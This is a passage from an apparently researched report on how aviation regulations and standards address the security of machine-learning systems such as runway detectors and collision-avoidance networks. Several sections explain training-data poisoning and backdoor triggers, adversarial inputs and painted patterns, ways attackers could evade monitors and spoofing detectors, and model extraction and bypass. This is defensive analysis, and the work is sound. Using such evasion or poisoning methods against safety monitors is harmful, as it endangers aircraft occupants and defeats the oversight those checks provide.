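The 2022 regulation is worded broadly enough to include machine learning, although it does not mention it. A design organisation must identify everything that could be exposed to information security risks, including the "equipment, systems, data and information" that contribute to its work. For the runway detector, the list would include the photographs, the labels, the training computers and the store of finished models. The organisation must also identify its interfaces with other organisations, such as the company that supplies the photographs.

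It then assigns each risk a level, based on the potential for the threat scenario to occur and how severe the safety consequences would be. If a risk is unacceptable, the organisation must make the scenario less likely, reduce its consequences or avoid the risk. For example, it could avoid the risk from a pretrained model by training its own.

The organisation must update the assessment when its systems or interfaces change, or when the knowledge behind the assessment changes. The October 2025 experiments could be such a change in knowledge. If a manufacturer had rated poisoning as unlikely because nobody could alter 0.1% of its pictures, it would have to reconsider that reasoning.

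If the organisation finds an incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, it must notify the authority as soon as it knows, and normally send a report within 72 hours. It must also require contractors that could expose it to such risks to report security events. A labelling firm would probably be such a contractor.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Annex (Part-IS.D.OR)* (2023) includes the supply chains and development computers of design organisations in its examples of threat scenarios. It warns that people can no longer trust the software and data on a compromised system, and that stolen technical details could help attackers prepare more sophisticated attacks. An attacker with a stolen copy of the detector could study it to work out how to influence the training of the next version.

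EASA's longer set of questions and answers, *Information Security (Part-IS)*, explains that the agency uses "information security" instead of "cybersecurity" to include physical and other analogue threats. Bribing a labeller to mark runways in the wrong place would therefore presumably count as a threat, even if the labeller logged in with a valid password.

#### What Part-IS leaves open

The regulation requires organisations to manage their risks but sets no technical requirements for training data. Each organisation defines its own risk levels, so one manufacturer might compare every label with a survey while another inspects a sample. An organisation could also comply fully and still buy photographs that someone had already poisoned.

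Part-IS does not list companies that only sell or label photographs among the organisations that must comply. It affects them indirectly, through the manufacturer's risk assessment and contracts. Its rule on contracting gives the authority access to contractors on request, but the rule concerns firms that take over information security management, so it probably doesn't cover buying photographs. Companies that work only on certain light aircraft are exempt, and an authority can exempt others that show they pose no information security risk to aviation safety. EASA gives a carpet maker as an example of a company that might qualify for this second exemption.

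Part-IS also requires organisations to detect departures from normal performance, but a backdoored model performs normally until the trigger appears. A good management system does not by itself give the authority evidence about a particular model, so the applicant still has to supply it when seeking approval for the aircraft.

### ER-039/RR-005 on aviation data

WG-72 and SC-216 have written a report on protecting data in general, EUROCAE's *Report on Aviation Data Security* (ER-039/RR-005, 2025). According to its published scope, the report defines a security life cycle for aviation data, provides a framework that regulators and standards committees can use to set minimum, consistent security objectives, and makes recommendations for securing airborne software.

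The framework is the most useful part for machine learning because it is meant for both new and existing types of data. A committee could use it to write objectives for a runway photograph at every stage from the camera to the archive. WG-114's security subgroup would be an obvious user, although the published scope does not mention training data.

Until a committee does this, the report gives an applicant little to comply with. EUROCAE states that the software recommendations are not a formal means of compliance. They would apply most directly to the program that runs the model on the aircraft, which is already the best-protected part of the system. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, the committees also published ER-040/RR-007 in 2025, on information security management systems for aviation organisations. That report should help companies with Part-IS, but its title does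 not suggest that it covers data sets.

### Controlling who can change the data

Part-IS requires an organisation to establish the identity and trustworthiness of people with access to the systems and data it covers. The slides from EASA's November 2024 *Part-IS Implementation Workshop* recommend matching the level of trust to the person's role, rather than trusting everybody or nobody. A background check may cover education, previous jobs, gaps in employment and criminal records, and the employer can keep monitoring conduct afterwards.

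A background check won't catch everyone, so the slides combine it with access control and separation of duties. In a machine-learning project, the people who label the training images should not be able to change the test set, and the people who train the model should not be able to edit the records of the data. Someone who wanted to hide a false label would then need help from another team.

Having two people label each picture independently is another form of separation. Suppose 20 people label 100,000 pictures, and a computer assigns each picture to a random pair. A single dishonest labeller would disagree with an honest colleague over every label he moved. Two accomplices could agree on the same false position, but only for the pictures they shared, which would number about 526 because there are 190 possible pairs.

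That could still be enough for a backdoor. But if a third person checked a random tenth of all pictures, they would see about 53 of those 526, and would almost certainly catch the accomplices if they had moved every label they shared. Double labelling also catches honest mistakes, since two people rarely make the same one. However, it does not protect against someone who changes the labels in the database after both people have finished.

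These controls weaken along the supply chain. A manufacturer can check its own employees, but its photo supplier may have hired a labelling firm that uses freelancers in several countries. The manufacturer could ask for double labelling in the contract, or buy unlabelled photographs and label them itself.

### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

A provenance record for a photograph might state who took it, when and with which camera, who labelled it, and what has changed since. Hashes connect the record to the files. The supplier computes a hash for each picture together with its label, then signs a list of the hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the list for 100,000 pictures takes up 3.2 megabytes. If anyone later changes a single pixel, the hash of that picture no longer matches the list.

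The supplier needs to hash each picture together with its label. If it hashed them separately, an attacker could swap the labels of two pictures without changing the contents of any file, and all the hashes would still match.

As with a signed model, the signature proves where the list came from, but not that the data were sound when it was signed. Signing earlier leaves less time for tampering. A camera that signed each picture on capture would rule out later retouching, but someone could still have altered the scene beforehand, for example by placing a sign beside the runway.

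Ordinary processing, such as cropping a picture or correcting its brightness, changes the picture's hash, just as an attacker's retouching would. Engineers therefore need to keep the original and record each step, so that somebody else can repeat the processing and check that the result has the expected hash.

#### From the data set to the aircraft

To document training, engineers can record the software versions and the hashes of the data set and the finished weights. But if the training computer produces this record, an intruder who controls the computer can falsify it. Even an accurate record shows only which files were on the disk, and compromised software could have changed the pictures in memory. Repeating the training on a separate computer provides stronger evidence, within the limits described above.

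The record must also cover the conversion of the model for the aircraft's computer. Rounding the weights produces a new file with a new hash, so engineers can't compare it directly with the hash from training and could miss an edit made during the conversion. If the conversion always gives the same result, a second engineer can repeat it on another computer and compare the two hashes before anyone signs the file.

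From then on, the weights can reach the aircraft the same way as other software. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Software Distribution Security White Paper* (2020) counts aviation data and databases as software, and a file of weights fits that description well.

Signatures also have to last, because an airliner may fly for decades and future quantum computers could break some of the signing methods in use today. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, an airline working group is preparing a 2026 update of ATA Spec 42, an industry specification for digital security, to account for these computers. A manufacturer that moves to a new method will have to re-sign its archived data sets and weights. It should check the old signatures and re-sign the files while those signatures are still reliable, because a new signature on an altered file would make the file look genuine.

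## Hostile inputs to a model in operation

A signature can show that an aircraft is running the model its supplier approved, but it does not cover the inputs the model receives in flight. An attacker can influence what the camera and radio receivers pick up without changing the training data or the weights. An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has chosen or altered to make a model give a wrong output.

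### Robustness to small changes

Suppose the runway detector takes a picture x and gives a position h(x). An attacker adds δ, a list of changes to the pixels. The detector is *robust* at x if, for every possible δ,

‖δ‖ ≤ ε implies ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ t

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which researchers often measure as the largest change to any single pixel. The limit ε is the largest change the engineers consider, and the tolerance t is the farthest the answer may move. If ε is 2 shades of grey and t is 5 metres, changing each pixel by up to two shades must not move the runway's estimated position by more than five metres. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels can have up to 5^10,000 altered versions within this limit. That number has 6,990 digits, so engineers need a mathematical proof to cover them all.

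The definition applies to one picture at a time and requires the answer to be stable, but not necessarily correct. A detector that always places the runway 200 metres too far left, whatever the attacker does, is therefore robust. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) avoid this problem by measuring the error from the aircraft's true position. Their system is robust if its largest error over all the changes they allow stays within a safety limit.

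Robustness to natural variation, such as fog, glare or sensor noise, is separate from adversarial robustness. A model can pass a test of one kind of robustness and fail a test of another. Vidot and colleagues list adversarial robustness, shifts in the data and physical attacks as different sub-domains, and survey only the first.

A model that passes an ε test may fail on natural variation because ordinary changes can be very large when measured pixel by pixel. If a camera rolls by 1°, a point 500 pixels from the centre of the picture moves by about nine pixels. A pixel that showed dark grass may now show white paint, a change of perhaps 200 shades. An ε of 200 would include this picture but an enormous number of meaningless ones too, and no detector could give the right answer for all of them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues,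 2026) makes this argument for camera movement in general.

A model that withstands fog and sensor noise can still fail under attack, because an attacker searches for the worst disturbance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that real-world shifts have been studied less than handcrafted perturbations, the kind an attacker would use.

### Which process covers a hostile input

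Security engineers have to analyse a hostile input only if it counts as an IUEI, and the American and European definitions differ slightly. The FAA's definition refers to "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" and includes the effects of external systems. The scopes of ED-202 and ED-203, as published in the online standards catalogue GlobalSpec, refer to "electronic information" and only to the "logical effects" of external systems. Both definitions exclude physical attacks and jamming.

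Safety engineers ask whether the system works under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The table shows how the two processes appear to apply. No regulator is known to have ruled on painted or projected images.

| Hostile input | Security process | Safety process |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern painted near a runway | Unclear | Covers similar scenery that occurs by accident |
| Projected image | Probably, if it shows something false | Covers glare that blinds the camera |
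| Forged satellite-navigation signal | Yes for large aeroplanes, but ASTM exempts it for small ones | Covers faults and lost signals |
| Forged ADS-B message | Probably for large aeroplanes, but ASTM exempts it for small ones | Covers faulty or missing reports |
| Corrupted data link | Yes, if an attacker alters the data | Yes, if noise or a fault does |

#### Painted and projected images

A painted pattern is arguably an IUEI because somebody deliberately feeds false information to an aircraft system through its camera, with the same effect as editing the picture on its way to the computer. On the other hand, the attacker only paints a field and uses no electronics, and "unauthorised" is an odd word for a farmer painting his own barn roof. The European wording further weakens the case for inclusion, because paint isn't electronic information.

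The safety process arguably also covers the painted pattern, since a runway detector must cope with roads, greenhouses and old markings. If the pattern resembles any of these, engineers should have tested something like it. But safety engineers think of scenery as occurring with some frequency, and a pattern designed to fool one particular model has no natural frequency. Neither process clearly covers such a pattern, and Delseny and colleagues state that they do not address cybersecurity, although their white paper discusses robustness at length.

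A projected image fits the security definition better. A projector, or a drone carrying lights, is an external system, and a false runway edge is information, so its influence on the detector could count as a logical effect. But light is electromagnetic radiation, and a beam that only blinds the camera closely resembles jamming. A sensible boundary would be to treat false content as an IUEI and blinding as a loss of function for the safety process, because a system can usually detect that its camera is blinded but can't easily detect that a runway edge is false.

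#### Forged signals and altered data

The FAA names "GPS and satellite-based augmentation system digital data" among the sources of vulnerability, which supports treating forged satellite navigation as an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI). The definition of an IUEI includes the effects of external systems, so reading it to cover forgery that alters no digital data is more convincing than reading it to exclude such forgery. For example, a receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal, so a genuine message that arrives one microsecond late adds about 300 metres to that distance. A forger can also mislead every receiver on the aircraft at once, so the spare receivers that protect against faults don't help. Russian electronic warfare already disrupts satellite navigation in parts of Europe.

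ADS-B is missing from the FAA's list, but the list only gives examples. Forged ADS-B messages probably fall under the definition, because it covers unauthorised use and modification of information as well as unauthorised access. This holds even if sending a forged message is not unauthorised access, given that the receiver is meant to accept broadcasts from anyone.

A data link between the camera and the computer is the easiest case. An attacker who alters the pictures commits an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI), while random noise is a safety matter. Engineers may not know which of the two has occurred. Under EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), applicants should consider an IUEI as a possible origin when someone reports an occurrence in service.

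The same guidance calls for "security-oriented robustness testing" of protections and, when necessary, testing from an adversary's perspective. An authority could apply that wording to adversarial inputs. But the guidance does not specify an ε, a tolerance or a list of changes to try, so each applicant would have to propose its own.

### Experiments on runway and taxiway vision

Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the company Safe Intelligence, studied a model that indicates to the pilot whether the runway is visible. They treated the ground as flat and calculated how each pixel could change as the camera moved. They then used a program called a verifier to try to prove that the model's output would stay the same under all these changes. The proof succeeded for 16% of test pictures when the camera could shift by 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it could rotate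 by 1°.

The model may still work on the other 84% or 99%. The calculation allows somewhat more change in the pixels than a real camera movement would cause, so a proof can fail even where the model works. The researchers also had not trained the model for robustness. Still, an applicant would have little proof to show an authority.

Theau and Ducoffe, who work at Airbus and the French institute IRT Saint Exupéry, looked for actual failures. In their system, a neural network marks the four corners of the runway and a second program computes the aircraft's position from them. The researchers altered 100 pictures by rolling the camera and changing the contrast, and compared three ways of finding the worst combination:

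- a gradient attack, which uses the internal calculations of the model to decide which way to adjust the roll and contrast
- a random search
- a global search, which divides the range of rolls and contrasts into boxes and concentrates on those that could still contain the worst case

The gradient attack did no better than random search. With up to 10° of roll and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the median error it caused levelled off at about 500 metres, while the global search caused more than 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per picture. An engineer who used only the gradient attack, a standard tool for testing classifiers, could have overestimated the system's robustness.

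Theau and Ducoffe set their safety limit at 1,000 metres, which is far too loose for a landing. Even on a separate set of 1,000 unaltered pictures, the median error was about 200 metres. They also counted a missed runway as an error of 5,000 metres, although a system that finds no runway can report that it found none. At close range, about 15° of roll was enough to make more than 90% of cases fail. They call robustness guaranteed where the search found no such breakdown up to 45°, but a search that stops after a limited time can't guarantee that.

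#### Taxiing

Researchers have also run many experiments on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from a picture, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. Each steering action changes the next picture, so small errors can add up. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

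*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) used a learning algorithm to find the most likely image disturbances that would make a taxiing network fail. In a simulator, the algorithm found disturbances that guided the aircraft off the runway, and the gaps between the centreline dashes were especially vulnerable. By contrast, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) added an ordinary tyre mark to the simulated runway and found that it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. The two studies may not have used the same network, but together they suggest that a network's response to a harmless natural mark reveals little about how it would respond to a deliberate one.

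Some runway markings can cause vision-based controllers to fail even without an attacker. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a network that confused a runway marking with the centreline. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), well-lit markings caused failures, while the aircraft's own evening shadow made little difference. An attacker might cause similar failures by painting markings on the runway.

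#### From the simulator to the ground

A printed adversarial patch has to work despite changes in light, distance and camera. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports that physical patches fooled a detector of cars in aerial images, although their effect depended on lighting, weather, season and distance. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites work in which differences between cameras strongly affected how reliably a patch worked.

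Distance would be a particular problem for an attacker who placed a pattern beside a runway. If the aircraft's camera were 1,000 pixels wide and covered 40°, a sheet ten metres across would take up about five pixels from three kilometres away and 29 from 500 metres. An attacker would need a very large pattern to affect the early part of the approach, and airport staff would be more likely to notice it.

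### Collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its logic is stored in large tables, and engineers have trained neural networks to reproduce them using less memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that a wrong output could turn the drone towards the aircraft it is meant to avoid.

The networks receive the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading and the speeds of both. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of 45 networks to use. *Prophecy* (2025) lists the five possible answers as clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Each network has only 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights.

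In 2017, Katz and colleagues used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex, a program that proves properties of neural networks, such as that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each neuron either passes on a positive number or replaces a negative one with zero, so 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ (2³⁰⁰) possible combinations of states. Reluplex rules out large groups of these combinations at once.

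The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) now uses the same networks as a routine benchmark, with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds for each. The limit keeps the total below six hours, but a verifier may not solve every problem in time.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a network violates a property. One of the older methods in its comparison ran out of time on every ACAS Xu problem. Such a probability is useful for ordinary traffic, but less useful if an attacker can choose the encounter.

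A 2022 paper by Bak and Tran, cited in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), examined the effects of the network's advice over time. According to its title, the compressed early prototype "is unsafe". A network can satisfy every property that engineers check for single moments and still direct two aircraft through a series of turns that ends in a collision.

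Even a flawless network can't protect against false inputs. If the aircraft relied on ADS-B and an attacker broadcast the position of a nonexistent aircraft straight ahead, the network would correctly advise a turn. Every proof about the network would still hold, but the aircraft would turn unnecessarily, possibly towards real traffic.

### Detectors for forged surveillance data

Machine learning may help to recognise forged ADS-B messages. Akerman, Habler and Shabtai (2019), in *VizADS-B*, trained a network on sequences of images representing air traffic and used it to detect unusual movements. They inserted five kinds of attack into five datasets, and the network detected most of them. The method requires no new sensors and no change to ADS-B, which has no effective built-in security.

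*Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents SODA, a detector that protects ground stations. The researchers built a transmitter and sent forged messages over the air in a radio-proof chamber, which is a more realistic test than editing recorded data. They considered forgers on the ground and aircraft that broadcast another aircraft's identity. SODA outperformed several simpler machine-learning methods.

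A detector of this kind is itself a model that an attacker can try to fool. *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024) describes a method for generating false drone sensor data that can be adjusted until a detector no longer flags it. It argues that most existing defences work best when the attacker sticks to a fixed strategy. The ADS-B results are encouraging for attacks like the five Akerman and colleagues inserted, but an attacker who has a copy of the detector could keep altering a false flight path until the detector classifies it as normal.

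### Defences and their limits

#### Proofs and adversarial training

Robustness is harder to prove over a wider range of changes to the input. Durand and colleagues proved it for 76% of pictures of handwritten digits when the camera could turn by 1°, 25% at 5° and none at 10°. Large models also take much longer to check, and a runway detector with 20 million weights has about 1,500 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

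Engineers can make a model more robust through *adversarial training*. At each step, they search for the small change that most increases the model's error on a training picture, and then adjust the weights to reduce that error. In symbols, they look for the weights θ that minimise

Σ max L(h_θ(x + δ), u), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L measures how far the answer is from the correct label u. The model learns to resist the changes in the search, but not necessarily others. Durand and colleagues found that even adversarially trained networks could be very vulnerable to camera movement. For networks that recognise traffic signs, they couldn't prove robustness for a single picture under any of six kinds of movement, although many of those attempts ran out of time.

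#### Input monitors

A monitor checks each input, or the model's reaction to it, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a monitor for drone guidance detected 91% of attacks in about a thousandth of a second. An earlier method detected 70%, but on a different task, so the comparison is rough.

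False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. If a camera takes ten pictures a second during a two-minute approach, a monitor that wrongly rejects one picture in 1,000 will raise an average of 1.2 false alarms per approach. Requiring several rejections in a row before raising an alarm would reduce this number, but would give an attacker a short time to act unnoticed.

*LARD 2.0* (2026) describes a landing system with a monitor modelled on RAIM, the method satellite-navigation receivers use to check whether their signals agree. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the system can use the extra information to check whether the corners fit together. If an attacker disturbs one corner, the corners probably won't fit together. But a projected runway whose corners are all shifted consistently would pass, because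 it looks exactly like a real runway seen from a different place.

Another approach adds a margin around the detected runway. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) tests a statistical method that sizes the margin to contain the runway in a chosen share of cases. Like the 3/n bound on clean tests, the method's guarantee assumes that new pictures resemble the earlier ones, and an attacker can break that assumption.

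#### Comparison with other sensors

Comparing the camera with satellite navigation forces an attacker to deceive both in the same way, but a small deception of just one can still go undetected. If the camera is normally accurate to 15 metres and satellite navigation to 10, honest readings can differ by 25 metres, so the alarm has to allow for at least that much. An attacker could then often shift the runway's apparent position by 20 metres without triggering the alarm. On a runway 45 metres wide, that would bring the aircraft almost to the edge.

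The comparison may also be unavailable when pilots most need the camera. Theau and Ducoffe describe vision-based landing as a backup for times when satellite navigation or the radio landing system is degraded, jammed or unavailable. Inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own movements, don't depend on outside signals. But their errors grow with time, so these sensors could reveal a sudden jump in the runway's apparent position more easily than a slow drift.

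With only two sources, the system also can't determine which one is wrong. An attacker who can't mislead the aircraft might instead make the sources disagree, forcing the crew to abandon the landing. Abandoning the landing is usually much safer than relying on a false position, but repeated go-arounds use fuel and increase the crew's workload.

### Model extraction and model bypass

*Model extraction*, which the Aerospace Industries Association calls a "model logic threat", means obtaining a working copy of a deployed model. An attacker could use the copy to influence future training or to search for weaknesses in private. A signature doesn't prevent extraction, because it reveals changes to a file but doesn't hide the contents. The supplier would have to encrypt the weights and protect the key on the aircraft's computer.

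Keeping a model's weights secret also gives only limited protection. The global search in Theau and Ducoffe's experiment worked without them, because it only needed to submit pictures and see the model's outputs. Someone with a second-hand detector might be able to run the same search even if its weights were encrypted.

In a *model bypass*, the attacker creates conditions in which the system doesn't use the model. For example, an aircraft might switch from its camera to satellite navigation when a monitor detects that the picture is too bright. An attacker could dazzle the camera to force the switch and then forge the satellite signal. Switching to satellite navigation and following the signal would each be reasonable separately, but together they would let the attacker influence the aircraft.

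According to the association's 2024 paper, industry guidance doesn't address extraction or bypass. But engineers can already do a lot about bypass with the airworthiness security process. The switch between camera and satellite navigation is ordinary software with a written specification, so they can trace who could trigger the switch and require the system to check the satellite position before relying on it.

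## Coordinating security and safety objectives for machine learning

Safety engineers would judge the switch from camera to satellite navigation by how often the camera fails and how reliable the backup is. Security engineers would ask who can trigger the switch. If the two groups work separately, each may approve the design based on an assumption the other knows is wrong.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) notes that aviation, nuclear energy, power grids and other established sectors have historically distinguished safety objectives from security objectives. In aviation, different committees also write the standards for each. For a machine-learning function on an aircraft, WG-63 and S-18 address failure conditions, WG-72 and SC-216 address attacks, and WG-114 and G-34 address the model.

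### What coordination requires

Suppose an airliner has a landing aid that uses a camera to find the runway and shows the runway's position to the pilots, who fly the aircraft themselves. The aid also compares the camera-based position with satellite navigation and warns the pilots if the two differ by more than 25 metres. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the concrete uses of machine learning for aircraft.

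The safety and security engineers first need to agree on how severe each outcome is. If the aid shows the runway 50 metres too far left without a warning, the pilots could descend towards the grass beside it until they saw the real runway. Suppose the safety engineers rate this as hazardous, but the security engineers rate an attack with the same effect as only major because they expect the pilots to notice in time. The security engineers might then choose a lower SAL than the safety assessment implies. If they are right about the pilots, the safety engineers should lower their rating too.

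Security findings also have to reach the safety assessment. A hazardous failure condition on an airliner usually leads to DAL B, and neither ED-324 nor EASA's current policy allows a model at that level. With EASA's agreement, the safety engineers might still accept DAL C for the model because satellite navigation provides an independent check. Suppose the camera is wrong by 50 metres once in 10,000 flight hours and satellite navigation once in 100,000. Both would be wrong in the same hour about once in a billion flight hours, a hundredth of the accepted rate for a hazardous condition.

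A security engineer then points out that one attacker could lay out a pattern beside the runway and forge the satellite signal at the same time. The calculation is still correct for accidental failures, so this finding doesn't necessarily raise the DAL. But the satellite comparison doesn't protect against this attack, so the manufacturer needs another measure, such as a comparison with the inertial sensors. The safety engineers then have to assess that measure, because if it rejects correct positions, crews will abandon landings unnecessarily.

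The groups must also agree on who is responsible for the training data. The machine-learning team might assume the security team has vetted the company that supplies the photographs, while the security team regards the photographs as outside the aircraft's security perimeter. Both teams could then complete their work without anyone checking whether the photographs were genuine.

### The joint report on safety and security

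S-18 and WG-63 are preparing a joint report, AIR8480, on how safety and security affect each other during development. The report could usefully explain when a security finding should reopen the safety assessment and who must approve a change that affects both safety and security.

Little about the information report is public. RTCA's minutes of the December 2025 plenary of WG-72 and SC-216 mention it in one line, which describes its subject as "Safety-Security interactions" and gives no date. Neither SAE International nor EUROCAE appears to have published the report since. As an information report, it will be advisory, and nothing public indicates that it will cover training data.

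During a discussion of security logging at the same meeting, one member said that the risks from logging also needed to be examined from a safety standpoint. For instance, a logging program that filled a computer's memory during an attack could slow down the function it was meant to protect.

### The industry complaint of February 2024

In a February 2024 paper, the Aerospace Industries Association complained that the committees writing machine-learning standards were addressing unintentional errors but ignoring deliberate attacks. A three-person working group from Honeywell, Northrop Grumman and GE Aerospace prepared the paper. Two of them attended the December 2025 plenary of the security committees, so the complaint came partly from people who work on the security standards.

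The association's main argument is that leaving security out of the first standard might delay the use of machine learning, even if the committee finished the standard sooner. To have a system certified, an applicant has to show that the system is free of vulnerabilities that could affect safety. Without guidance on vulnerabilities specific to machine learning, "it may be impossible to demonstrate compliance", and an authority cannot approve a system without evidence of compliance.

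The association asked G-34 and WG-114 to review the threats and put protections into the first issue of their standard. It wanted the guidance to cover:

- models that companies train or run on the ground, as well as those on aircraft
- the computers and software used for training
- models that take over work now done by people

The last item matters because aviation often relies on a person's training and licence where it has no certified software. If a model replaces a licensed inspector, for example, there may be no existing software standard that obviously applies to it. Ground-based air traffic software has its own development standard, DO-278A/ED-109A, but the association said there was no security standard to accompany it.

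It also proposed assurance levels for the aspects unique to machine learning, so that applicants would do more work where the risk was greater. Protecting the training data would be part of learning assurance. To avoid duplicating the work of a new committee that RTCA planned to create, it suggested that G-34 and WG-114 write the standards for development and approval, while RTCA examined particular technologies and uses.

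An applicant could probably negotiate its security evidence for each project. EASA can set special conditions for a project, and the FAA can record an agreement in an issue paper, as it did for Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser. But each negotiation takes time, and two applicants may agree to different requirements.

#### The committee's reply

WG-114 approved a security subgroup, SG9, in July 2025, 17 months after the complaint. The committee still excluded information security from the first issue of ED-324, so the association did not get the protections it had asked for. It may have been too late to add them without further delay.

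The committee plans an advisory report on the subject. Among the groups SG9 intended to consult, G-32 could contribute its work on tools and supply chains, and S-18 could help connect the security findings to the safety assessment. Although WG-72 lends expertise to WG-114, SG9 does not appear in the security committees' December 2025 minutes. RTCA (2026) circulated an agenda for their June 2026 meeting with four subgroup reports, none on machine learning, though members may have discussed the subject under regulatory updates or new business. SG9 has no known publications so far.

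### EASA's information security objectives

European applicants can work from three security objectives in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. The right-hand column below applies them to the landing aid.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Example for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| IS-01 | Identifies security risks that affect safety, both for the system and for its data sets | Considers painted patterns, altered labels and attacks prepared on a stolen copy |
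| IS-02 | Documents how it will reduce the risks specific to machine learning | Plans survey checks of labels and a comparison with inertial sensors |
| IS-03 | Validates and verifies that these measures work | Plants false labels to see whether the survey check finds them |

IS-01 goes further than the ordinary airworthiness security process by naming the data sets. EASA suggests that applicants consider three kinds of attack: evasion (its term for adversarial inputs), poisoning, and oracle attacks. In an oracle attack, someone submits carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs. EASA warns that this can lead to worse than the loss of trade secrets, because the attacker can use what he learns to design the next attack.

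For aircraft, applicants still follow AMC 20-42, adapted to machine learning. EASA refers them to a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for lists of threats and protective measures. EASA notes that some of ENISA's measures for machine learning appear to match its own learning-assurance objectives, so one activity may count towards both.

#### How much the objectives demand

EASA allows some architectural measures to compensate for learning assurance or explainability that an applicant can only partly achieve. For example, an independent monitor might make up for some uncertainty about how the model reaches its answers. EASA does not allow such compensation for information security, so a manufacturer that adds a monitor to the landing aid must still meet all three security objectives.

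EASA also expects protection to become ineffective sooner than it does for conventional technology, because no known measure works in every case. It therefore wants systems that can fail "safely and securely" under a new kind of attack. If the landing aid detected an attack, it might fail safely by removing the runway symbol and telling the pilots to use another source. To fail securely as well, it would have to ensure that the attacker did not control that source.

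The paper is less helpful on how to verify that a model has not been poisoned. As an example of a technique to use before the model enters service, it gives STRIP, which blends a suspicious picture with several others and checks whether the model's outputs change. They normally would, but a strong trigger can keep them the same. This can expose a picture that contains a trigger, but engineers who do not know the trigger may have no such picture to test. STRIP is also designed for models that sort pictures into classes, so the landing aid, which outputs a position, would need a modified version.

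The three objectives do not specify how many false labels a check must find or how large an attack the model must withstand. EASA calls its suggested methods "anticipated" means of compliance, and an applicant must agree on the details with the agency for each project. The table of contents in the draft of Issue 2 lists a separate section on adjusting the information security objectives to the level of risk.

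#### Proposed Issue 3

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules or logic) and covers advanced automation in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

The announcement does not mention changes to the security objectives, but the wider scope makes those objectives more important. If the landing aid steered an aircraft with no pilot aboard, nobody in the cockpit could see that it had misjudged the runway's position. The same attack could then have a more severe effect, and both the DAL and the SAL might have to rise.

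### Article 15 of the AI Act and EASA's proposed rules

The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to a summary by Bauer Group, the cybersecurity part requires protection against unauthorised access and manipulation, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and model poisoning (tampering with a pretrained component).

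Article 15 applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the requirements of Section 2 into account when it makes certain aviation rules on AI. An applicant for a type certificate would therefore comply with EASA's version of Article 15, and the applicant's obligations would depend largely on what EASA includes in it.

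In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to both the AI Act and the basic aviation law. According to the National Law Review, the resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

#### NPA 2025-07

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2. According to RTCA's minutes of the December 2025 plenary, the notice "does not cover cybersecurity", although Section 2 includes Article 15, which does.

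EASA's other descriptions of the notice are consistent with the minutes. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article for the aviation training industry, EASA lists the main elements as technical robustness, explainability, the reduction of safety risks, human oversight and expertise. EASA also describes rules for tracing data, controlling its quality and keeping data sets independent, but doesn't describe any protection against attack. The notice therefore most likely covers the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15 and leaves the cybersecurity requirements to other rules.

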